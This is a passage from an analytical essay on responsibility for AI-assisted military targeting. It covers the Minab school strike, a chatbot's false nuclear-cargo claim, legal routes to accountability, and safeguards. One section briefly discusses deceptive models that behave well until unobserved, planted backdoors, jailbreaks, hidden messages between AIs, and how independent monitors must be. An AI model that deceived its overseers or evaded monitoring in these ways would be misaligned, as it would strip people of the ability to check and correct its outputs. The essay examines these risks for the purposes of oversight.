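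The Maritime Executive calls the chatbot's claim a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. The manifest may instead have listed something ambiguous, such as industrial parts that also have nuclear uses, and the chatbot gave the more alarming interpretation. Inventing the claim would be a fault in the model, while misinterpreting an ambiguous entry might be closer to a mistake, because the chatbot may not have had access to the information needed to resolve the ambiguity.

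As with refusals of unlawful orders, most of an accurate system's alarms could still be false when it is looking for something so rare. If one in every 1,000 ships that analysts examine carried nuclear components, a chatbot that caught every one but wrongly flagged 1% of the other ships would flag about ten harmless ships for each ship carrying components. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would make a real find more likely, but the alarm should still have been the start of an investigation.

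The counterfactual test gives a clearer answer here than for Minab. The analyst would probably not have sent the report if he had checked the chatbot's claim against the manifest and the original intelligence, and he would have had nothing to report if the chatbot had described the cargo correctly, so both faults were necessary. An organisational cause probably contributed too, since CNN reported that different parts of the military use different AI tools with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying their output.

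### An old record and a new claim

At Minab, the correct information existed, and so did warnings that the record might be wrong. People had made the false classification years earlier. Software may then have helped carry it into an attack that moved too fast for anyone to correct it. In the ship case, a chatbot created the false claim, and commanders had no warning that it might be wrong. The analyst's mistake fits earlier experiments on automation bias well, because he accepted a machine's answer that he could have checked.

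They fit the commanders less well. The report looked like any other intelligence report, so the commanders may have thought they were trusting a colleague. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment were wary of machines, but such wariness doesn't help soldiers who don't know that a machine produced the claim. The analyst's second use of AI, to format the report, might therefore have done as much damage as the first.

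People also had different chances to catch errors in the two operations. Boarding a ship takes time, and senior officials have a strong reason to ask where the intelligence came from when a boarding might start a conflict with China. The school was at one of more than 1,000 sites that the United States and Israel struck within a day. CNN's sources said errors like the one about the ship had happened before. If a chatbot had made the same kind of error about a building in Iran that week, people might not have caught it before the building was struck.

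## Who is responsible once the decision has been delegated?

Knowing what caused the Minab strike would not settle who should answer for it. People can cause a death without deserving blame, as when a child runs in front of a careful driver. Some philosophers argue that when a machine makes the decision, there may be nobody who deserves blame, even for a death that somebody ought to answer for. They call this a responsibility gap.

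### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that keep learning once they are in use. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It detected the surrender and killed the soldiers for a reason of its own, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

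The argument has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning machine will do, including the people who built it and the people who use it.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either. Sparrow's reason is that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.
4. So a learning machine can cause a harm for which nobody deserves blame.

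In Sparrow's example, the programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could behave unpredictably, and the commander who sent it did not choose its target. Sparrow also holds that an army fights justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

### Replies to each step

Critics have attacked every step. The first step is too strong if it requires foreseeing the particular harm. A drunk driver knows that he might hit someone, though not whom, and people blame him for taking that risk. A commander can likewise know that a weapon sometimes picks the wrong target without knowing when it will next do so.

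*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) compares autonomous weapons to other engineered products, for which somebody has to decide how much failure is tolerable. On this approach, the manufacturer is responsible if poor work makes the weapon fail more often than the tolerated rate. The officers are responsible if they use it in conditions it was not built for, and the officials who set the tolerance are responsible if they set it too loosely. If everyone did their job and the tolerance was reasonable, a death may be nobody's fault, as when a freak storm brings down a well-built bridge.

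In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects the claim that commanders lack control. Generals don't aim their soldiers' rifles either, but they can decide whether to send the soldiers and with what orders. The comparison is imperfect because a soldier who commits a massacre can also be blamed for it and a machine can't, but that is a reason to expect more of the commander. Responsibility is harder to assign when the commander had control but no way of learning about the risk, so the dispute is again about what the commander could have foreseen.

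Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people hold others responsible in several ways, some of which can extend to machines. They may demand an explanation or try to correct future behaviour. Engineers could correct the software that misclassified a seed warehouse as an ammunition store. This would protect other merchants, but the families of the eleven workers would probably not feel that anyone had answered for the deaths.

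Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks for more detail about when responsibility gaps occur and why they would be bad. If the worry is that people will become careless, a state can make companies and armies pay for accidents whether or not anyone deserves blame.

These replies are strong against a general claim that delegation leaves nobody responsible, and stronger still for decision-support software. Sparrow's aircraft acts alone, but in the warehouse case investigators can question the officer who approved the strike, the commander who set the pace and the company that tested the labels.

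The blame that individuals deserve need not add up to the size of the harm. Suppose five people each overlook something small and eleven workers die. Each may deserve a reprimand, but perhaps none deserves a punishment that seems to match eleven deaths. This can happen in any large organisation, and software can make it worse by involving more people, such as those who supplied the training data or chose the threshold.

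### Blame for the nearest human

A responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, while Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines who actually gets it. Elish describes blame falling on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

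One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it look closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made the accident worse by relying on the panel, and much of the early blame fell on them.

The Uber crash of 2018 led to a similar division of blame. The company's engineers had disabled the emergency brake, but Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault too, since investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But she was still in a crumple zone, because she took nearly all the criminal blame for a crash that several people could have prevented.

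A reviewer with 20 seconds per target is in a similar position, because the record of a mistaken strike will include his name but not the quota that left him so little time. Punishing him will do little to prevent similar mistakes if most careful reviewers would have approved the same strike.

Diffuse responsibility may also cause errors. Rona (2026) argues in *The Iranian School Strike* that people who use AI in targeting have less reason to avoid mistakes because it is hard to hold them accountable. If so, blaming junior reviewers would motivate people who often lack the time or information to prevent mistakes, without giving their superiors more reason to prevent them.

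### How observers divide blame

Elish worked from historical cases. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea in experiments about cars in which either a human or a machine drives and the other can step in. Their main result is the paper's title, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. The commander who approves a false nomination without opening the second photograph is in much the same position as the driver when both have erred, so observers might underestimate the software's part in the error.

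In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart had 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system sounded, the more willing participants were to say that it knew of the risk and to blame it. The results also suggested that blame shifted from the human user to the system. An army that describes its targeting software as highly intelligent might therefore make its commanders look less responsible, even though the description doesn't change what they knew.

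Two studies examined military decisions. *AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, described to participants a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and 51% about the drone. Among these participants, more than 80% thought the missile should be launched, whoever was deciding.

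Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while their blame for the machines depended much less on which option the machine chose. Malle and colleagues think this is because people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike. In their view, a human who launches can share the superiors' justification, but people apply that justification less readily to a machine.

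James Igoe Walsh's *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015) found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, and also assigned some responsibility to its designers and programmers. The public, at least in surveys, seems to think that someone is still to blame after a decision has been delegated.

All four studies asked ordinary respondents about invented stories. Their results differ on whether people blame the human or the machine, and seem to depend heavily on how the machine is described. That is a good reason for investigators to establish what each person knew before anyone judges how blameworthy they are.

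### The duty to check

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, assigns responsibility before anyone is killed. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duty to take precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

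People cannot pass the duty to software. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) applies this principle to how staff set up a system. Planners can choose which datasets the software draws on, and such systems can flag old data and prompt further checks. Marta Bo, a researcher at the institute, argues that feeding the system outdated information without using these functions would itself breach the duty.

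What is "feasible" depends on the time, information and resources available. Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that it also depends on rank. A junior officer cannot order new satellite images of every old target, but a very senior commander may be able to. If the seed merchant leased his warehouse a week before the strike and no record showed it, the officer and the commander may both have done everything feasible.

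A false label can also defeat a separate legal check. Before a strike, officers must ask whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the file lists a building as holding only ammunition, they will expect few civilian deaths, and the strike will seem proportionate. A lawyer who reviews the same file will reach the same answer. Verification therefore matters more than the later steps, which all rely on it.

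A breach of the duty to take precautions is unlawful, but it is not automatically a war crime. Rona, who worked on the definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court (ICC), says the drafters of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, deliberately left this breach out. They thought the standard was too vague to justify sending people to prison.

### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. For a consequence such as a death, a person has intent if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted the second test as requiring virtual certainty, so knowing that a death might well happen is not enough.

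Suppose software wrongly labels a civilian building as an arms depot, and a commander approves it as a target. If he believes the label, he does not intend to attack a civilian building, even if he was careless in believing it. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility when it removes the required mental element.

A commander who delegates on a large scale can be nearly certain about the programme and unsure about every strike in it. Suppose that a share *p* of approved targets is wrong and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong strike among *n* is:

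1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

In the earlier invented example, reviewers had 20 seconds per file, and 9.5% of the targets they approved were wrong. The commander would expect any one target to be lawful, but over sixty strikes the chance of at least one wrong target is about 99.7%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The commander's lawyer could answer that the crime is directing an attack at civilians, and that the commander directed each attack at what he took to be a military target. The defence would probably have the better argument under the current wording of the crime, because courts usually examine particular attacks.

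### The dispute over recklessness

The commander in that example delegates recklessly, because he knows of a serious risk of harm and disregards it. Article 30 mostly rules out ICC liability for recklessness, but customary law also covers war crimes. It requires that they be committed "wilfully", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes recklessness.

Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, gives the case for including recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in 2003 that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". In 1999 the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town without wanting to kill civilians but takes a high and unjustifiable risk of doing so. Cassese thought a court could convict that person.

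The US military generally reads "willfully" as meaning deliberately. After US forces hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, their investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". On the broader reading, investigators would also have had to ask whether anyone had consciously taken an unjustified risk.

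The tribunal's cases solidly support the broader reading, but most of them concerned people who fired into areas where they knew civilians lived. A commander who approves a list of supposedly military buildings is further from the harm, and a court would have to decide how great a risk he knew about and whether he had a good reason to take it.

Bo suggests that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. This could help prosecutors, who can rarely prove directly what a commander was thinking. But a commander who didn't check at all may never have thought about the risk, which is negligence. Warnings that he saw and dismissed are better evidence, because they show that he knew about the risk.

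### Commanders, subordinates and states

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are also responsible for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known that the crimes were happening or about to happen, and did not take all reasonable measures to stop or punish them. Civilian superiors, such as a defence secretary, are responsible only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

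Article 28's "should have known" standard applies only if someone under the commander has committed a crime, so it may not cover careless delegation, even though its wording seems to fit. Software cannot commit a crime, and a reviewer who believed the software's label probably did not commit one either. The law comes closest to Sparrow's gap here, because a commander who replaces a murderous unit with a faulty system may remove the crime on which his own responsibility would depend.

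Domestic military law reaches further. Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a court-martial can convict someone of dereliction for neglecting a duty that they knew about or should have known about. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person meant to hit civilians. However, Article 92 covers only people in uniform, not a civilian defence secretary or an engineer at a software company.

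A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court convicts anyone. As Human Rights Watch notes, a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and nobody faced criminal charges.

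| Route | What it requires | Does it cover reckless delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take precautions | A failure to do what was feasible to verify the target | Usually |
| Article 30 of the Rome Statute | Intent and knowledge, read as virtual certainty | Rarely |
| War crimes in customary law | A wilful and serious violation | Yes on the broad reading, no on the US reading |
| Article 28 of the Rome Statute | A crime by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about | Only if a subordinate committed a crime |
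| Article 92 of the US military code | Neglect of a known duty | Yes, for people in uniform |
| State responsibility | A breach by the state's forces | Yes, if the delegation led to a breach |

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions about the school. The mission, made up of independent experts appointed under the UN Human Rights Council, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. Its report is not legally binding. Reasonable grounds are enough to justify a criminal investigation, but a conviction would need much stronger proof.

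Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission thought the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the naval compound next door. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The main legal question was then what US forces knew. The mission wrote that the United States directed the strikes while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes, Tehran crackdown*, 2026). It judged that the failure to update the intelligence and to confirm that the building was still a military target went beyond negligence. In the terms of the dispute above, the mission found recklessness and treated it as sufficient for a war crime.

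Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, US forces had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to fit with accounts in which the school was simply an old entry on a list, though both could be true. If staff expected to find a particular person there that morning, they had good reason to look at recent images, and the failure to notice a playground would be harder to excuse.

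The mission acknowledges in paragraph 126 of its report that its evidence included no US responses to its requests and no full disclosure of the Pentagon's inquiry. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reproduces that paragraph. The article finds the mission's analysis unconvincing, although it treats US war crimes during the conflict as beyond doubt. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

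One difficulty is that the quoted finding describes "the United States" as aware of the risk. A state can owe compensation for what its forces did, but a criminal court has to convict a person, so it would have to ask who was aware of what. According to public accounts, the analyst who wrote the note knew that the site had changed, but nothing in those accounts indicates that this analyst approved the strike. The commanders who approved it may not have seen the note. The state therefore had all the information, although perhaps no individual did.

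Recklessness does not require full information, and the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old data may have known enough to be reckless. The seriousness of the risk depends on how many of the sites in old entries had become civilian buildings, and nobody has published that figure. If it was one in a thousand, a commander might reasonably have thought the risk to any one site was small, but at one in twenty, striking a fixed site without checking it again would be much harder to justify.

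### A narrower reading and the American reply

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March analysis, reached a less severe conclusion about criminal guilt, judging a war crime under the Rome Statute unlikely because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to know that the building was a school. It still called the failure to verify the site an independent violation of the law of war. It also considered the strike a breach of the rule against attacking civilian objects, although the United States allows for a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful.

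Just Security also considered command responsibility unlikely unless someone had specifically warned commanders about the wrong classification. CNN's report about bypassed warnings, published in July after that analysis, only partly strengthens the case against the commanders, since the warnings reportedly concerned old data in general and not this building. Just Security also described the test for commanders as knowledge or conscious disregard, which is closer to the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. The Statute's "should have known" test for military commanders would give them less protection, but prosecutors would still have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime.

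According to the analysis, dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge, if investigators can tie the failure to update the record to a particular person. The analysis also raises the question of whether officers could have checked again between missiles. Three struck the compound in succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second hit. If officers knew the result of the first strike before releasing the others, they had another chance to check. If they had programmed all three in advance, the decision to forgo that chance came earlier.

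Rona thinks US law may go further. The War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 rule that armies must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. He argues that this covers a school, so failing to take precautions would be a crime under US law even though it isn't one under the Rome Statute. The rule does not mention schools, and a US court might well reject the argument. Rona expects no prosecution under the present administration, but he finds no time limit that would prevent a later prosecution.

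Rona sees no route to a trial at the International Criminal Court, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. He thinks the people who set the policies behind the strike are more exposed to prosecution elsewhere than those who carried it out. A subordinate who fired the missile would be liable only if he knew the order was unlawful or if it was manifestly unlawful, and an order to hit a supposed naval building would not look unlawful.

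The Trump administration rejected the UN report. According to the Associated Press, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council and did "not give credibility to findings in this report". As reported, neither statement addressed what commanders had known about the data.

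In earlier replies, American officials mostly denied intent. According to Kumar, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the United States would not deliberately target a school. Trump said in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked one. These statements are probably true and would be a good answer to an accusation of misuse, but the mission accused the United States of recklessness, which does not require an intent to cause harm.

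### Between malice and accident

The five legal categories discussed for Bob's business AI, from intent to accident, can all apply to the seed warehouse, even when the building, the bomb and the eleven workers are the same in each case.

| What the commander knows and wants | Legal category | Misuse or misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| He knows that it holds seed and wants the town to starve | Intent | Misuse |
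| He wants to destroy the arms depot next door and knows that the blast will kill the workers | Oblique intent, though the strike may be lawful if the harm is not excessive | Neither |
| He knows that many labels are out of date and skips the check to save time | Recklessness | Not misuse; the software may or may not be misaligned |
| He does not know that labels go out of date, but a careful commander would have found out | Negligence | Not misuse; the software may or may not be misaligned |
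| He makes every feasible check, but no record shows last week's lease | Accident | Neither |

Misuse covers only the commander who wants the workers or the town to suffer. Misalignment describes the software, so calling a failure misalignment doesn't show whether the commander ignored a warning or never received one. Delegation makes the cases in the middle rows more common, because a commander who relies on a system usually wants a lawful result and knows something about how often the system fails.

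The legal categories depend on what each person knew about a risk and what they did about it. Investigators can ask this about the officer who approved a strike, the commander who set the quota and the official who cut the staff who would have checked. They can also ask it about an engineer who knew that the software treated night deliveries as a sign of ammunition and released it anyway.

After Minab, Senator John Kennedy told reporters, "It was a mistake." The word "mistake" could describe recklessness, negligence or an accident. The commanders would owe the families an explanation of why nobody had checked, unless it was an accident.

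## Which safeguards depend on telling misuse from misalignment?

US Central Command changed its targeting procedures after the Minab strike while the Pentagon's findings about who was at fault were still secret. Armies often have to act before they know who was at fault, because an investigation can take years and another strike may happen the next day. It therefore matters which safeguards they can adopt before fault is established.

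### What the two problems share

Ngo, who proposed dropping the distinction, bases the technical half of his argument on comparisons like these:

- A developer worried about misuse monitors what people ask a model to do, and one worried about misalignment monitors what the model does. Both need much the same logs and alarms.
- A saboteur could give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave harmfully. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees a chance to pursue other goals. Either way, testers have to look for rare inputs that abruptly change the model's behaviour.
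- A user can jailbreak a model by wording a request so that it gets past the safety training. One AI could also send another a hidden message that leads it to do harm. Developers have to block harmful inputs in both cases.

The comparison about monitoring works well for the warehouse cases, because the same records can reveal both misuse and misalignment. Suppose an army records every request, label and approval. If a commander asks for grain stores in a town he wants to starve, an auditor can find the request. If the software has learned to treat night-time lorries as a sign of ammunition, an auditor can find that too, by comparing its labels with what the buildings turned out to contain.

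But the auditors need different kinds of independence. An alarm about a commander's requests is useless if it goes only to the commander, and an alarm about a model is less useful if it comes from a copy of that model, which may share the fault. An army could address both problems by sending alarms to someone outside the commander's control and having a different model or a person check them. This would work whether the commander or the model was at fault, but only because its designers had considered both possibilities.

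The comparison between backdoors and deceptive goals is weaker. A saboteur has to choose a trigger in advance, such as a symbol painted on a roof. A deceptive model might react to any sign that it is no longer in a test, such as live radar data, which testers may find hard to fake. An army that finds a backdoor needs to know who planted it and what else that person had access to. If the deceptive behaviour came from ordinary training, there is no saboteur to look for, and a new model trained in the same way may have the same problem.

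Ngo describes the analogies as "fairly strong" but gives no measurements of how often a tool built for one problem catches the other. His argument is most convincing for detecting problems and less so for fixing them, because an army often has to know the cause of a problem before it can fix it.

### Safeguards that depend on who was at fault

Prosecution depends on what a person knew and wanted. Taking away an officer's account helps only if the next officer would behave differently. If the model is the problem, restricting it to a few trusted officers could make things slightly worse, because fewer people could notice its errors. Developers' limits on military use would not solve that problem either, since they can rule out a purpose but cannot correct a faulty label.

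Changes to training depend most clearly on this distinction, because making a system more obedient can be the right remedy or the wrong one. If a system destroyed a bridge that its commander wanted to keep, engineers might train the next version to follow orders more closely. If the system obeyed a commander's order to starve a town, engineers might train the next version to refuse such orders.

| Safeguard | Must the army know who was at fault? | Reason |
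|---|---|---|
| Recording requests, labels and approvals | No | Auditors can use the same records to examine people and software |
| Planting false nominations to test reviewers | No | The test counts the errors that get through, whatever their cause |
| Limiting the area, duration and number of strikes | No | The limit caps the harm from any cause |
| Checking old intelligence again before a strike | No | A new check can catch a false record, a faulty label or a lie |
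| Prosecution | Yes | The court has to establish a person's state of mind |
| Withdrawing someone's access | Yes | It helps only if that person was part of the problem |
| Retraining the model | Yes | It helps only if the model was part of the problem, and the right change depends on how |

### Rules about handing over a decision

Several of the safeguards that work without a diagnosis are rules about delegation itself. They apply when a commander hands over a decision, before anything has gone wrong. One detailed list is in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a United Nations group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Among other things, it would have states:

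- limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including by learning as it goes;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time;
- test it in realistic simulations and train the people who use it.

Suppose a weapon is limited to three attacks within two square kilometres and one hour. If the limits work, it can hit no more than three wrong targets, whether the cause is a cruel commander, a faulty model or an old map. The limits don't make individual attacks more accurate, so an army would still need other safeguards.

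For a decision-support system, a similar rule could cap the number of nominations each reviewer receives per hour. A commander who wanted more targets would have to find more reviewers. The cap would address the quota that leads to 20-second reviews, without anyone having to prove what the commander intended.

Another approach is to decide which judgments people should keep making. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armies cannot maintain their current form of oversight if targeting moves at machine speed, and that allied governments should redesign it before they fully integrate these systems. Summers notes that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the army could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike might still anger a third country whose support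 a peace settlement needs. Fixed rules cannot settle whether the army should strike, so this judgment is a good candidate to leave to people. But a policy adviser who receives hundreds of files an hour will not be able to make it properly.

### What existing standards require of the human

The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive still appeared to be current policy in July 2026, when Just Security argued that its definitions needed an update but not an overhaul.

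A nominal approval would probably satisfy the requirement about judgment, which concerns what the weapon's design allows. A commander who gives reviewers 20 seconds per target has not changed the design. The directive also requires people who use these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and a lawyer could argue that a 20-second check breaks that rule. Adding a nominal approval could even reduce scrutiny, because a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, and the directive generally exempts such weapons from the senior review.

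States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted by consensus a final report containing elements for a possible future instrument. These include a requirement for human judgement and control, according to the chair's summary in a United Nations transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Türkiye said that the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

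The convention's 128 parties then met in Geneva, where on 21 November they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a consensus rule. It reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations.

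The parties instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is fair compared with another mandate only to talk, but it leaves states without new binding rules until at least 2028.

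A nominal approval would have trouble meeting the experts' December 2025 draft, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for a human to assess the legal obligations, and for states to reduce automation bias as much as possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) described the specific measures in a later draft as practical guidance on human judgement and control. However, the December draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A government could argue that a weapon that needs a signature falls outside this definition, even if the signature is only nominal. Maven probably falls outside it too, because it is a decision-support system.

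In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't cover conventional targets. It also doesn't guarantee a meaningful decision, since a president with five minutes to respond to a false warning would still be the one deciding.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Requiring only that humans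 be involved is a very low standard, because even the Israeli officer who described himself as a stamp of approval would meet it.

| Standard | Status | What it asks of the human | Would a nominal approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US military policy | "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Probably, and it might exempt the weapon from senior review |
| Draft UN text of December 2025 | Not binding, and since revised | Judgement and control suited to the context, including a legal assessment | Probably not, but it might take the weapon outside the definition |
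| US–China statement, 2024 | Political commitment | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Arguably |
| US–China understanding, 2026, in Bessent's account | Unwritten | Involvement in military decisions made with AI | Yes |

None of these standards requires an army to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Unless someone measures this, or at least checks that reviewers have the time, information and authority they need, a state can claim to comply while its reviewers catch almost none of them.

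### More AI checks after Minab

In September 2026, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws partly on Bloomberg, reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the school strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

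These changes address what seems to have gone wrong at Minab. Software can compare old and new images of every site on a list much faster than analysts can, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Detecting a new playground is also probably easier than identifying an unfamiliar object in a single image, the task on which Maven had scored poorly. Public information could help where images can't, since business listings had reportedly included the school.

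The objection is that the army is using more AI to catch errors that it may have missed partly because it relied on AI. If Maven flags nothing, a busy reviewer might treat that as proof that the record is current, which would be an omission error. To see when this would matter, suppose in an invented example that 50 records on a list of 1,000 sites are out of date, and reviewers working alone find 30 of them.

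| | Outdated records missed |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 20 |
| Software finds 40, and reviewers keep checking as before | 4 |
| Software finds 40, and reviewers check only flagged sites | 10 |
| Software finds 25, and reviewers check only flagged sites | 25 |

The second row assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the software's, which is unlikely if both use the same images. Relying completely on the software is still an improvement if it finds more errors than the reviewers did, but makes things worse if it finds fewer. Central Command could find out which is true by planting outdated records, as with false nominations.

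The Yeshiva World also reports that Maven cannot by itself correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst's correction could still fail to reach them, as the note about the Minab school did. Commanders reportedly bypassed earlier warnings about old data, so more flags will help only if somebody has to resolve them before a strike. It is not clear that the new procedures require this. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly mistakes.

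### Trusting a system with one task or with many

Armies will sometimes have good reasons to delegate to a system they know is imperfect. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives exact conditions under which this is rational, based on the system's values, accuracy and reach (the options and situations open to it).

To delegate every possible decision, the principal has to trust the agent's beliefs totally, even if they have exactly the same values. For any quantity *X* and any amount *t*, this means:

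E<sub>principal</sub>[*X* | E<sub>agent</sub>(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

The test requires the principal to expect *X* to be at least *t* whenever she learns that the agent does. If their values may differ, a stricter test requires her to agree with the agent about which of any two actions is better, once she knows what it believes and wants.

The principal can delegate a single kind of decision under much weaker conditions. In one of the paper's examples, which concerns bets on rain, the agent gives a 60% chance of rain when she would conclude that rain is certain, and 40% when she would conclude that it won't rain. The agent is far too cautious, and will refuse some bets that she would accept if she knew its forecast. But without the forecast she would have to guess, so she does at least as well on every bet by letting the agent decide.

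Reach can matter even when an agent's judgment is no better than the principal's. In another example, the principal can choose whether to open three boxes with uncertain payoffs, while the agent can also open two better ones. On the paper's figures, she would average about 0.67 per box and the agent 1.9, so she could pay the agent a fee of 1 per box and still gain by delegating. But reach can also make delegation worse if it gives the agent access to more harmful options. When software lets an army plan a thousand strikes in a day, most of those strikes might never have come up for approval without it, so the software does more than improve decisions the army would have made anyway.

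A targeting example shows why the right answer for one task can differ from the right answer for many. An officer recognises 60% of ammunition stores and wrongly approves 1% of civilian buildings. A system recognises 95% of the stores but wrongly approves 5% of civilian buildings, because its training rewarded finding stores and barely penalised wrong labels. The system is better than the officer at telling stores from civilian buildings, but its training gave wrong strikes a different weight than the commander would. The commander can use it on 1,000 candidate buildings at a remote base, 1,000 in a town, or both.

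| | Remote base | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition stores among the candidates | 900 | 200 |
| Civilian buildings among the candidates | 100 | 800 |
| Officer approves | 540 stores, 1 civilian building | 120 stores, 8 civilian buildings |
| System approves | 855 stores, 5 civilian buildings | 190 stores, 40 civilian buildings |
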